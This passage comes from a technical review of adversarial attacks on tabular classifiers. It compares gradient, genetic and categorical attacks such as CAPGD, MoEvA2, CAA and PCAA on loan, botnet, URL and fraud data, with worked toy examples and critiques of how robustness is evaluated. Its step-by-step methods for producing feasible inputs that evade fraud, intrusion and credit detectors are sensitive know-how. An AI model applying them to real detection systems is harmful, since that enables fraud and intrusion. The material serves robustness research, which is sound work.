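ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k/⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where K is the number of iterations and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With K = 1,000, the step size starts at 0.1ε and stays there for 142 steps before it drops to a tenth of that. With K = 10, it drops to a tenth after every single step: 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If each gradient has length one, the ten steps together cover at most 0.111ε, about a ninth of the budget. C-PGD could hardly leave its starting point.

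The loan results fit this reading. In 2024, C-PGD had no measurable effect on any of the five LCLD models, although in 2021 it had a feasible success rate of 9.85% on a different LCLD network with a smaller budget. The 2024 comparison shows that CAPGD works well in ten iterations. It probably exaggerates CAPGD's advantage over C-PGD run for enough steps, though C-PGD's weak 2021 results give little reason to expect it would catch up.

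On CTU-13, CAPGD had no success against any of the five models. For at least TabNet, this failure is not evidence of robustness, because the genetic attack MoEvA2 reduced the model's robust accuracy from 96.1% to zero within the same budget. Feasible adversarial rows existed, but CAPGD did not find them. CAPGD still adds up hundreds of penalties with equal weights, so the 2021 explanation about conflicting gradients could apply to it too.

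Running CAPGD for more iterations seems to help only a little. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of CAPGD iterations inside CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD failed. Going from 10 iterations to 100 lowered robust accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points on any dataset, and had no effect on CTU-13. The effect on CAPGD alone is probably larger, because MoEvA2 may already succeed on some of the rows that a longer gradient search would solve.

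### Which parts of CAPGD matter

The appendix reports an ablation, in which Simonetto and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured robust accuracy again. Higher numbers mean a weaker attack. Five of the twenty cases show the pattern:

| Dataset and model | Full CAPGD | No repair at each step | No start from the original row | No random start | No adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
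| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 34.6% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 42.3% |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1% | 38.3% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% |
| LCLD, VIME | 2.6% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% | 7.3% |

On URL and WiDS, the adaptive step size matters most for every model, and repair makes no real difference. Much of CAPGD's improvement there comes from better optimisation, which would help an attack on images just as much. Repair doesn't help on URL because it acts only on equalities, and URL's relations are inequalities and if-then rules.

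Removing repair weakens the attack on LCLD, the dataset with the instalment formula. Robust accuracy rises from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet and from 2.6% to 17.9% for VIME. Removing either of the two starting points weakens the attack on all three datasets where it works, so each starting point succeeds on some rows where the other fails. Simonetto and colleagues did not test the attack without momentum, so momentum's contribution is unknown.

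No component made any difference on CTU-13, because the full attack already had no effect there.

### Scaling the attack by correlation

A simpler approach uses correlations between features in place of written rules. C-IFGSM, which Tian and colleagues published in 2020, modifies an iterative sign-gradient attack similar to PGD. As Simonetto and colleagues describe it, the attack stores correlations between features in a matrix and multiplies the signs of the gradient by the matrix's entries. The products determine the size and direction of each feature's change.

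Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, leave the gradient step alone and change the budget. Instead of ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε they require ‖Wδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the matrix W makes some changes count as larger than others. They try several choices of W:

- Weights based on each feature's correlation with the label, or on its Shapley value (a measure of how much the feature contributes to the model's output), so that important features may move further.
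- A mask that restricts changes to features an attacker can manipulate.
- The inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which turns L2 distance into *Mahalanobis distance*. This counts a change as small if it follows the usual pattern of variation in the data.

Suppose that loan amount and instalment, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.95. Raising both by one gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. Raising one and lowering the other by one gives about 6.3, although the Euclidean distance is the same. The changed budget therefore discourages the move that plain PGD made in the toy example.

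A correlation cannot enforce the exact formula for a loan's instalment. A larger loan with a somewhat larger instalment follows the correlation, but the instalment will usually be wrong. The projection that Erdemir and colleagues define shrinks every part of the change by the same factor, which limits how far the row moves but does not turn it towards a consistent one. A correlation can also count against a valid change. At 1% a month, a borrower who extends a $10,000 loan from 36 to 60 months lowers the instalment from $332 to $222. That change is consistent with the formula, but it goes against the correlation between amount and instalment. Correlations cannot express that a count must be whole, or that an address containing "http" must contain a slash. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that such attacks produce rows that are more restricted but not fully feasible.

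Erdemir and colleagues generated altered rows for a different purpose, to train more robust models, and an approximate rule may be enough for that. They tested a detector of malicious PDF files against an attack that modifies the files themselves. With standard training, the detector stopped 11.1% of the attacks. Training on ordinary PGD examples raised this to 87.4%, and training with the Mahalanobis budget raised it to 92.9%.

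### Gradient attacks since CAPGD

CAPGD has become a standard test. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), for example, uses CAPGD and CAA to attack models that take labelled rows as context. But attacks inspired by CAPGD don't all enforce the same constraints. The one in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* keeps the momentum and adaptive step size but enforces only feature ranges, not types or relations, and treats every feature as mutable. The paper states these limits and calls its method "constrained PGD" instead of CAPGD.

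Zeng and colleagues use what they call unmodified CAPGD as a baseline for loans, but they class it as an attack that enforces no constraints during the search. After they discarded the infeasible rows, an average of 3.7 rows with changed predictions remained. They then added a projection onto the instalment formula and a mask for features that a borrower cannot change, both inside the search loop, and the average rose to 2,832.3 with the same budget. This is strong evidence for enforcing rules at every step on loan data, and it agrees with the LCLD results in the ablation. The increase is not an improvement on the 2024 CAPGD, which already has penalties and repair.

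Other researchers have changed how the attack returns to feasible rows. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, propose CARDIFF, which alternates a few PGD steps with refinement by a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. During refinement, the method also takes small steps that reduce the violation of the constraints. They compared it with earlier attacks on LCLD, measuring violation as the sum of squared errors over six relations:

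| Attack | Robust accuracy | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF comes much closer to satisfying the rules, while CAPGD fools the model more often. Neither column gives the feasible success rate. An average violation of 1.8 is small but not zero, and it could occur with many feasible rows or none. The accuracies also seem to count infeasible rows as successes, since plain PGD does better than C-PGD here but found no feasible loans in 2021. CAPGD's violation is surprisingly large for an attack that recalculates the instalment at every step. A few rows with huge errors may dominate the average, or the repair may not have been active. CARDIFF needs smooth constraints, so it can only approximate if-then rules.

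*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* addresses the weights of the penalties. For each constraint j, with violation vⱼ, its objective contains the terms

λⱼvⱼ + ½ρⱼvⱼ²

The attack alternates between changing the row to reduce the objective and adjusting the multipliers λⱼ to increase it, so a rule's multiplier grows while the row keeps breaking that rule. In the toy model, a penalty with weight one was too weak to change C-PGD's direction, but here the multiplier could grow until the penalty was strong enough. This *augmented Lagrangian* method gives each rule its own weight, which C-PGD and CAPGD do not. Two rules that push the same feature in opposite directions can still interfere with each other.

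The paper reports that a universal attack, which looks for one change that works on many rows, has success rates 2.90 to 47.90 percentage points above the strongest baseline. It also reports strong gains for a version that attacks rows individually, as CAPGD does. Both versions look for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed budget, and the paper's success rate counts successful changes of any size. A row that has changed a lot can therefore count as a success there but as a failure in the 2024 comparison.

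## How does genetic search find feasible adversarial rows?

A *genetic algorithm* starts with a set of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies, keeps the better ones and repeats. It doesn't compute gradients, so it can handle rules whose penalties have no useful gradient. C-PGD and CAPGD must leave those rules to a repair step. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues used this approach for MoEvA2 (Multi-Objective EVolutionary Adversarial Attack). In 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* still called it the state of the art among constraint-aware search attacks.

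### Three numbers for each candidate

MoEvA2 calculates three numbers for every candidate row. Lower is better for all of them:

- g₁ is the model's score for the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as the probability of default.
- g₂ is the distance from the original row.
- g₃ is the sum of the constraint penalties.

The attack succeeds when it finds a candidate with g₁ below the model's decision threshold, g₂ no greater than ε, and g₃ equal to zero.

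C-PGD combines misclassification and feasibility into one number, so its results depend on how heavily it weights the penalties. An earlier genetic attack on a bank's credit system had a similar problem because, as Dyrmishi and colleagues note, it required tuning a weight for each objective by hand. MoEvA2 avoids this by keeping its three objectives separate.

### One generation, step by step

The search starts with a population of identical copies of the original row. It then repeats a cycle, called a generation, with three steps:

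1. **Crossover.** The algorithm picks two parents from the population and two positions in the list of columns. A child takes the columns between those positions from one parent and the remaining columns from the other.
2. **Mutation.** The algorithm randomly changes some of the child's mutable features. It keeps every feature within its range and leaves immutable features alone.
3. **Selection.** The children join the population, and the algorithm decides which rows survive into the next generation.

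The mutation step uses *polynomial mutation*, which makes small changes common and large ones rare. In its simplest version, the algorithm draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.5, it lowers the feature by this fraction of its range:

1 − (2u)^(1/(η+1))

If u is above 0.5, the mutation raises the feature by as much as 1 − u would lower it. A larger η makes small changes more likely. With η = 20, u = 0.4 lowers the feature by 1% of its range, u = 0.1 by 7%, and u = 0.001 by 26%. Most children therefore stay close to their parents, but a few end up far away.

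### Selection with three candidates

Selection uses *Pareto dominance*. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one.

Take the toy default model again, with the $10,000 loan, its $332.14 instalment and its 0.560 probability of default. Suppose that mutation and crossover have produced three candidates, and that two can survive:

| Loan amount | Instalment | Probability of default | L2 distance | Penalty |
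|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | $298.93 (matches the formula) | 0.548 | 0.060 | 0 |
| $11,000 | $332.14 (unchanged) | 0.523 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| $8,500 | $332.14 (unchanged) | 0.615 | 0.075 | 0.050 |

The $8,500 loan is worse than the $11,000 loan on every number, so it drops out. The $9,000 loan has the better penalty, while the $11,000 loan has the better probability and distance, so neither dominates the other and both survive.

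Adding the three numbers would give 0.608 for the $9,000 loan and 0.606 for the $11,000 loan, so a search that minimised the sum would rank the infeasible $11,000 loan slightly ahead. Doubling the penalty's weight would reverse the order, but Pareto selection doesn't require choosing weights.

Keeping both rows lets the search reach a feasible adversarial row later. If the search keeps raising the amount without changing the instalment, it fools the model at about $11,620, but the row is infeasible. If it keeps cutting the amount and the instalment together, the probability stays at or below both 0.56 and its starting value, and falls to 0.499 at $5,000 with an instalment of $166.07. That row is feasible and lies 0.30 from the original, within the L2 budget of 0.5 used in the 2024 experiments. A search that kept only the row with the lowest probability of default would have discarded the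 $9,000 loan that leads to this row.

With hundreds of candidates, the algorithm, called R-NSGA-III, puts all the non-dominated rows in a first group, the non-dominated rows among the rest in a second, and so on. It fills the next generation from these groups in order. When a group is too large for the remaining places, the algorithm chooses rows with different trade-offs between the three numbers, so that the population doesn't end up with only one kind of solution.

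### Why the search starts from a feasible row

In preliminary experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that starting the search from copies of the original row worked better than starting from random rows. The original satisfies every constraint, whereas a random amount, rate, term and instalment would almost never fit the loan formula. Random mutation would also be unlikely to produce the one correct instalment for a new amount. A search that starts from a genuine loan can keep the formula satisfied by leaving those four columns alone and changing others.

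The 2021 paper adds that crossover helps to preserve feasibility because children keep their parents' values. This keeps each value within its range, but it can still break a relation between columns. For example, if the parents are the original loan and the $9,000 loan with its matching instalment, both are feasible, but a child that takes the amount from one and the instalment from the other is infeasible. Whether this happens depends partly on how far apart the two columns are in the table.

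The search starts from the original row, which has a distance of zero and a penalty of zero, so no altered row can dominate it. An attack that keeps this row in the population can therefore report a feasible row within the budget even if it never fools the model. MoEvA2 found feasible rows within the budget for 99.98% to 100% of the attacked rows in every 2021 experiment, but this is weak evidence of its power. The feasible success rate is more informative because it also requires the same row to fool the model.

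### Results in 2021

| Model | Dataset | Raw success rate | Feasible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | LCLD | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Random forest | Malware | 100% | 39.30% |
| Random forest | URL | 32.06% | 31.89% |

On the same two neural networks, C-PGD had feasible success rates of 9.85% and zero. Simonetto and colleagues report similar results for L2 budgets from 0.5 to 8, so the large budget of 4 on CTU-13 does not explain the difference.

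Random forests were harder to fool. One likely reason is that a forest's score changes in steps. Each tree compares features with fixed cut-off values, so a small mutation that crosses no cut-off leaves the score unchanged, and selection cannot favor it even if it moves the row closer to fooling the model. On malware, the search fooled the forest every time, but usually with rows that broke a constraint.

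Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, his doctoral thesis, later ran MoEvA2 directly against new random forests and XGBoost models. The table gives accuracy before the attack and robust accuracy after it:

| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| URL | 96.2% → 52.7% | 97.4% → 27.3% |
| LCLD | 64.3% → 22.3% | 68.3% → 9.1% |
| WiDS | 52.2% → 5.2% | 80.4% → 38.0% |
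| CTU-13 | 95.6% → 92.2% | 97.3% → 76.3% |

Tree models are not generally safe from genetic search. The CTU-13 forest is the exception in both sets of experiments, and in 2021 it withstood a search of 1,000 generations.

### What the attack needs from the model

MoEvA2 works with any classifier that returns probabilities. It needs a score for each row it submits, but not gradients, the model's parameters or the decision threshold, because it pushes the score down as far as it can.

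A class label alone would not be enough, because it stays the same until a row crosses the threshold, so g₁ would show no progress until the search had succeeded. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 attack paper, uses MoEvA2 to represent attackers who can only query a model. It describes these attackers as receiving raw scores in one passage and a binary output in another, but only the description with scores fits MoEvA2.

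The attack also needs many queries. The 2024 experiments used 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, or 10,000 candidates to score for each original row. With 1,000 generations, the number is 100,000. An auditor with a copy of the model can run that many queries, but an outsider sending loan applications one by one could not.

### Why CAA combines two attacks

CAPGD takes seconds and MoEvA2 takes minutes, but each succeeds on some rows where the other fails. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues compared them with BF*, a search attack that treats versions of a row as points in a graph and looks for a low-cost path to a misclassified one. They counted successes over four datasets and five neural-network designs, pooling five runs of each attack. CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 rows, MoEvA2 alone on 953, and BF* alone on 5.

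The full overlap counts in Simonetto's thesis show how many more rows a second attack can solve. MoEvA2 succeeded on 1,310 rows where CAPGD failed, including rows that BF* also solved. CAPGD succeeded on 480 rows where MoEvA2 failed, and both succeeded on 6,252.

CAA, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, therefore runs CAPGD on every row that the model classifies correctly. It checks which outputs are misclassified, feasible and within the budget, and sets those rows aside. MoEvA2 then searches only from the rows that remain. The table gives ranges across the five designs, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 generations:

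| Dataset | Robust accuracy, MoEvA2 | Robust accuracy, CAA | Time, MoEvA2 | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 17.5–58.2% | 8.9–58.0% | 70–165 s | 17–73 s |
| LCLD | 0.8–55.4% | 0.0–53.6% | 49–124 s | 10–83 s |
| WiDS | 13.9–68.8% | 5.3–63.8% | 48–77 s | 25–59 s |
| CTU-13 | 0.0–95.3% | 0.0–95.3% | 98–157 s | 110–182 s |

CAA saved the most time on LCLD with the RLN network, where it took 10 seconds and MoEvA2 took 50, because CAPGD had already solved nearly every row. On CTU-13, CAPGD solved none, so CAA still had to run the whole genetic search and took slightly longer than MoEvA2.

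CAA, which combines CAPGD and MoEvA2, also finds more adversarial rows than either attack alone. On URL with VIME, robust accuracy is 56.3% under CAPGD and 56.5% under MoEvA2, but 49.5% under CAA, because the two attacks fail on partly different rows. CAA's largest gain over MoEvA2 is on LCLD with VIME, where robust accuracy falls from 24.1% to 2.4%.

Simonetto and colleagues describe MoEvA2 as the slower but more effective of the two attacks. It was more effective by total number of rows, but CAPGD gave a lower robust accuracy in 10 of the 20 combinations, including all five on WiDS. A search of 100 generations may have been too short for some of these combinations.

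BF* beat CAA only once, by 0.6 percentage points on LCLD with STG. It was slower than CAA in 17 of the 20 combinations. The largest gap was on WiDS with TabNet, where BF* took 10,472 seconds and CAA took 25.

### What happens when the search runs longer

In the main 2024 comparison, four of the five CTU-13 models kept some robust accuracy, and three of them kept at least 94%. Simonetto and colleagues then varied the number of generations in the genetic part of CAA and left everything else unchanged:

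| CTU-13 model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

RLN looks almost as robust as STG after 100 generations, but its robust accuracy drops to zero after 1,000. The shorter search missed feasible adversarial rows that the longer search found.

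Other common checks would not have revealed this. Raising the distance budget tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, left RLN at 94.0% when the search stayed at 100 generations. Increasing CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100 also changed nothing. Comparing 50 generations with 100 would have been misleading too, because the drop from 95.8% to 94.0% makes the curve appear to have levelled off.

The 2021 experiments suggest why the collapse is so sudden. On the earlier CTU-13 network, feasible success was 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. In a trial run of 100 generations, Simonetto and colleagues saw the model's score falling slowly without reaching the threshold. A row counts as a success only once its score crosses the threshold, so the success rate doesn't reflect earlier progress, and many similar botnet rows may cross at about the same time. The best score among feasible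 candidates is therefore a more useful warning than the success rate, because if it is still falling when the search stops, the search was too short.

Because of that trial, Simonetto and colleagues used 1,000 generations for CTU-13 in 2021. The 2024 paper says it follows the recommended settings for each attack, but its main comparison uses 100 generations for every dataset. As a result, its headline figures make RLN and VIME look much more robust on CTU-13 than they are.

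Longer searches also strengthened the attack on URL, where running 1,000 generations reduced robust accuracy from 49.5% to 28.5% for VIME, from 58.0% to 43.7% for STG and from 11.0% to 0.3% for TabNet. On LCLD they made no useful difference, and TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5%. The rise could be random variation or a side effect of the algorithm, which returns only its last population and may lose a successful row it found earlier.

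A single feasible row that fools a model proves the model is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove it is robust, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value for that budget. After *adversarial training*, in which a model also learns from attacked rows with their correct labels, VIME's robust accuracy on CTU-13 rose from 40.8% to 94.0% and RLN's from 94.0% to 97.1%. Those tests used 100 generations, at which the undefended RLN had also looked safe, so the defended models may be less robust than these figures suggest. *TabularBench* tested more than 200 models with CAA, so the length of the search could affect many published robustness figures.

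### Why two of the models hold

TabTransformer and STG survived 1,000 generations, which is much better evidence of robustness than surviving 100. But this result doesn't show whether the constraints protect them or the models themselves are hard to fool.

Simonetto provides a partial answer in his thesis, where he divides the 360 relations in CTU-13 into groups:

- Two equalities, one for packets sent and one for packets received, each require two sums to agree and involve 90 features.
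- 34 rules limit packets to 1,500 bytes.
- 324 inequalities relate statistics such as the minimum, maximum and sum for a port.

He then ran CAA with some constraint groups switched off. Removing the 324 inequalities lowered VIME's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 2.4%, so much of its robustness to a short search came from these constraints. STG stayed at 95.3% in every test, and TabTransformer never fell below 94.3%, even when only the packet-size rules remained. These two models therefore don't seem to depend on relation constraints for their robustness. They may rely mainly on features that the attacker cannot change, although these experiments cannot confirm this.

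The same tests support the earlier explanation of CAPGD's failure on CTU-13. Removing any single group of constraints didn't help CAPGD. But when Simonetto kept only the 324 inequalities, and then only a random tenth of them, CAPGD reduced TabNet's robust accuracy from 95.3% to 43.0%.

### Can extra constraints stop the search?

If constraints slow an attack, a defender might add more. Simonetto and colleagues tried this in 2021 by adding artificial either-or (XOR) columns, which are 1 when exactly one of two features is at or above its average. If the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $75,000, a borrower who earns $80,000 and requests $10,000 gets a 1. If an attack raises the loan to $16,000, both values are above average and the column must change to 0.

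They built the columns from pairs of the most important mutable features, and compared this defence with adversarial retraining on rows that MoEvA2 had produced. The table gives MoEvA2's feasible success rate:

| Model | No defence | XOR columns | Adversarial retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, neural network | 97.48% | 80.43% | 82.00% | 77.23% |
| CTU-13, neural network | 100% | 0% | 0.8% | not tested |
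| LCLD, random forest | 41.51% | 19.73% | 3.90% | 0.77% |
| CTU-13, random forest | 5.41% | 6.63% | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30% | 28.52% | 37.69% | 28.98% |
| URL, random forest | 31.89% | 20.99% | 22.14% | 15.94% |

The number of new columns may explain why the defence stopped every attack on the CTU-13 network but few on the LCLD one. The paper keeps the number of pairs, and so of new columns, below a quarter of the number of features. The most natural reading of its formula gives 5 paired features and 10 new columns on LCLD, and 19 paired features and 171 new columns on CTU-13. If one paired feature crosses its average while the others don't, 18 columns have to flip on CTU-13 but only 4 on LCLD. MoEvA2 has to find these flips by random mutation, unless it can fool the model without moving any paired feature across its average.

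The evidence doesn't show whether a longer search would defeat the defence. On CTU-13, Simonetto and colleagues used their standard 1,000 generations, about twice what the attack needed against the undefended network, and they don't report a longer run against the defended one. On LCLD, they plotted the attack's success for up to 100 generations and found that it grew more slowly with the XOR columns. They say the defence lowers the level at which success eventually settles, but 100 generations are too few to establish that, given how the results for RLN changed between 100 and 1,000.

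An attack may not need more generations, since it could recalculate the XOR columns after every mutation. Simonetto concedes in the thesis that adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, might breach it. The thesis presents the XOR experiment mainly as a test of how constraints hinder attacks, whereas the 2021 paper introduced it as a new defence.

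## How are categorical, one-hot and integer features attacked?

A gradient attack changes feature values by fractional amounts, but categorical and count features can take only certain values. An attack on these features must either convert the fractional results into permitted values or search only among permitted values from the start.

### What a gradient step does to a category and a count

Suppose a toy fraud detector uses two facts about a card payment: the device it came from and the number n of payments on the card in the past hour. One-hot encoding gives the device three columns, for desktop, phone and tablet. The probability of fraud is σ(z), where

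z = 1.5·desktop − 2·phone − 0.5·tablet + n − 3.6

A fraudster makes the third payment of the hour from a desktop. The row is (1, 0, 0) with n = 3, which gives z = 0.9 and a probability of 0.71, so the model flags the payment.

To lower z, the attacker subtracts 0.2 times the gradient of z, (1.5, −2, −0.5, 1). The device encoding becomes (0.7, 0.4, 0.1), n becomes 2.8, and the probability falls to 0.35. The model no longer flags the row, but the row is invalid because each payment comes from exactly one device and the number of payments must be an integer.

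The obvious repair is to round the count and keep only the largest entry of the device block. The largest entry is still the desktop, and 2.8 rounds to 3, so the repair restores the original row and undoes the attack. Yet several valid rows would have fooled the model:

| Change | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Desktop to phone | 0.07 |
| Desktop to tablet | 0.25 |
| 3 payments to 2 | 0.48 |

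The gradient correctly pointed towards a phone and fewer payments. The step was just too short to reach either.

### Rounding after each step, or at the end

If the toy attack repairs the row after every step, it returns to the original row each time and makes no progress. If it takes two steps before repairing, the device becomes (0.4, 0.8, 0.2) and n becomes 2.6. The largest entry is now the phone, and the repaired row has a fraud probability of 0.07. A single step would also be enough if the attacker multiplied the gradient by 0.3 instead of 0.2.

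An attack that waits to repair its rows works on fractional rows that the real system will never receive. The toy model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, but a neural network's gradient describes only the effect of small changes. The network's score for (0.4, 0.8, 0.2) may be a poor guide to its score for a real phone. Repair takes almost no computation, even with a thousand categories, but it guarantees only that the values are valid, not that they still fool the model.

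Silva and colleagues measured how much repair at the end can weaken an attack. They used their testing tool, AURORA, on an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a decision-tree method. The detector had two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state, and was 99.74% accurate. They attacked 1,000 network flows with HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, two image attacks that need only the predicted class.

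Without constraints, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into the one-hot columns for the connection state. In the constrained version, AURORA rounded the whole-number feature and kept one active category in each block. The table gives success rates, with no limit on distance:

| Attack | Aim | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Any change of class | 81.8% | 42.9% |
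| HopSkipJump | Make an attack look benign | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Any change of class | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Boundary Attack | Make an attack look benign | 100% | 12.2% |

AURORA applied the constraints only after each attack had finished, and Silva and colleagues note that some rows then missed their target class. The categories were probably also poorly chosen, because when every column of a one-hot block holds a huge, meaningless number, the largest one is a poor guide to which real category would fool the model.

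A2PM, a method for tabular data that received the categorical features and their combinations in advance, changed the predicted class of 89.2% of the flows, so the constrained figures don't show that the detector resists valid changes. A2PM took 0.17 seconds, compared with 196 seconds for constrained HopSkipJump.

AURORA's robustness score can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating robustness. The tool gives implausible rows so little weight that HopSkipJump's 81.8% becomes 0.12%. When Silva and colleagues tested the detector with only the unconstrained attacks, its worst-case score was 73 out of 100, which AURORA labels "robust". With the constrained attacks and A2PM, the score was 13. They present the score of 73 as a warning about testing with unsuitable attacks.

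Keeping the largest entry in each one-hot block also treats the blocks separately, so it can pair the UDP protocol with a connection reset, which only TCP has. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies between features to future work.

### Optimising probabilities instead of categories

A category has no gradient, but the probability of choosing it does. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, use this in an attack called PCAA. It works on a list of probabilities, one for each category of each feature:

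1. It draws random approximate rows from the current probabilities and estimates how the model's expected loss depends on each probability.
2. It adjusts the probabilities to raise that loss, with a penalty when too many features are likely to change.
3. After the last iteration, it draws 100 complete rows and looks for one that fools the model and changes at most ε features.

An ordinary random draw has no gradient either, so the first step uses a smooth substitute called *Gumbel-Softmax*. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability, divides by a "temperature", and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. For device probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and noise of (1, 0.2, −0.3), a temperature of 1 gives (0.37, 0.58, 0.05). A temperature of 0.1 gives (0.01, 0.99, 0.00), which is close to the one-hot vector for "phone" but still has a gradient. The final draws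 are real categories, so they need no rounding.

The number of changed features has no gradient, so the penalty replaces it with a sum of −log(probability of keeping the original category) over the features. A feature with a 10% chance of changing adds 0.11, close to the expected 0.1 changes, but one with a 99% chance adds 4.6, even though it can count as at most one change. This makes the best threshold for the penalty hard to know in advance, and Xu and colleagues ran the attack with several.

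They compared PCAA with two kinds of search. Exhaustive search tries every combination of categories for a few preselected features, while greedy search settles one feature at a time. The IPS data consist of sequences of 20 security logs, each with 1,103 possible values. The Splice data are gene fragments with 60 positions and 5 possible values. Here n is the number of features and d the number of categories for each:

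| Attack | Growth in model evaluations per row | IPS, 2 changes | IPS, 5 changes | Splice, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | nd + d^ε | 81.2% (2,028 s) | over 10 hours | 92.6% (8.3 s) |
| Greedy | nd + εd | 71.3% (38 s) | 91.2% (43 s) | 83.7% (0.9 s) |
| Greedy, features chosen by gradient | 1 + εd | 63.7% (2 s) | 82.4% (4.6 s) | 80.5% (0.04 s) |
| PCAA | does not depend on d | 80.5% (14 s) | 96.6% (15 s) | 92.9% (3 s) |

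PCAA is most useful when there are many categories. With only five, exhaustive search does as well in a few seconds. The number of model evaluations PCAA needs stays constant as d grows, but each evaluation gets larger, since the IPS attack has to handle 20 × 1,103 = 22,060 probabilities.

The method needs the model's gradients, and the model must accept fractional values in one-hot blocks during the search, so it cannot attack decision trees directly. It is not guaranteed to find an adversarial row even when one exists. It also draws each feature independently. Xu and colleagues explain that this does not assume the features are independent in the data. But independent draws cannot require the protocol and the state to change together or not at all, so many of the drawn rows could be infeasible on a table with relation constraints.

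### Greedy switching and its guarantee

A greedy attack tries every alternative category for every feature, keeps the single change that most helps the attack, and repeats. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) shortens this search by masking each feature in turn to find which ones affect the model's output.

The theory behind greedy attacks depends on *submodularity*, or diminishing returns, which means that a switch never helps more after other switches than it would have before them. Let g(S) be the highest wrong-class score the attacker can reach with switches from the set S. If g is submodular, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of switches. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that some neural text classifiers have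 this property under simplifying assumptions.

In many classifiers, changing one feature can have a larger effect after another feature has been changed. Suppose that changing the device or the email domain alone raises the score by 0.05, but changing both raises it by 0.50 because the model responds strongly only to the combination. Changing the card type always adds 0.10. If two changes are allowed, greedy search changes the card type first and ends with a gain of 0.15, although changing the device and email domain would have gained 0.50.

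Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, cover such cases with a *submodularity ratio* γ. This is the smallest ratio of the sum of the separate gains to the joint gain, here (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.2. The guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), or 18% for γ = 0.2. They prove a lower limit on γ for classifiers whose output changes smoothly enough, so the guarantee is strongest for the smoothest models. The proof uses the classifier's gradient, so it does not cover tree models, whose scores change in jumps.

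A greedy attack can meet the 63% guarantee and still fail, because the guarantee covers only how much the score rises. Suppose the best pair of switches raises the score by 0.50, and the attacker needs an increase of 0.40 to cross the threshold. A greedy attack that raises it by 0.32 meets the guarantee but doesn't cross the threshold.

Wang and colleagues use a greedy search that tests each new switch together with every subset of the earlier ones, which doubles the number of combinations in each round. On data like IPS, the first three rounds need 22,060, 41,914 and 79,416 evaluations, while trying every set of three switches would take about 1.5 trillion evaluations. Their faster version uses the gradient to choose a few promising features and searches only those.

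*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) avoids the doubling with an attack called FEAT. FEAT also uses the gradient to select the L most influential features, but then treats the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round it changes the feature with the highest sum of its average gain so far and a bonus for having been tried few times. After τ rounds, it recalculates the gradient and selects features again. The computation required for T repetitions is (L·d + τ)·T, which grows linearly with the number of categories, d.

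On IPS, with at most five changed logs, FEAT succeeded on 92% of rows after an average of 111 queries, while thorough greedy search succeeded on 80% after 37,000. The figure of 111 doesn't fit the query-count formula, which implies at least 1,103 queries for a single feature. The implementation may have screened categories differently or counted a batch of rows as one query. PCAA reached 96.6% on the same dataset, but neither paper includes results for the other's attack, and the target models may differ.

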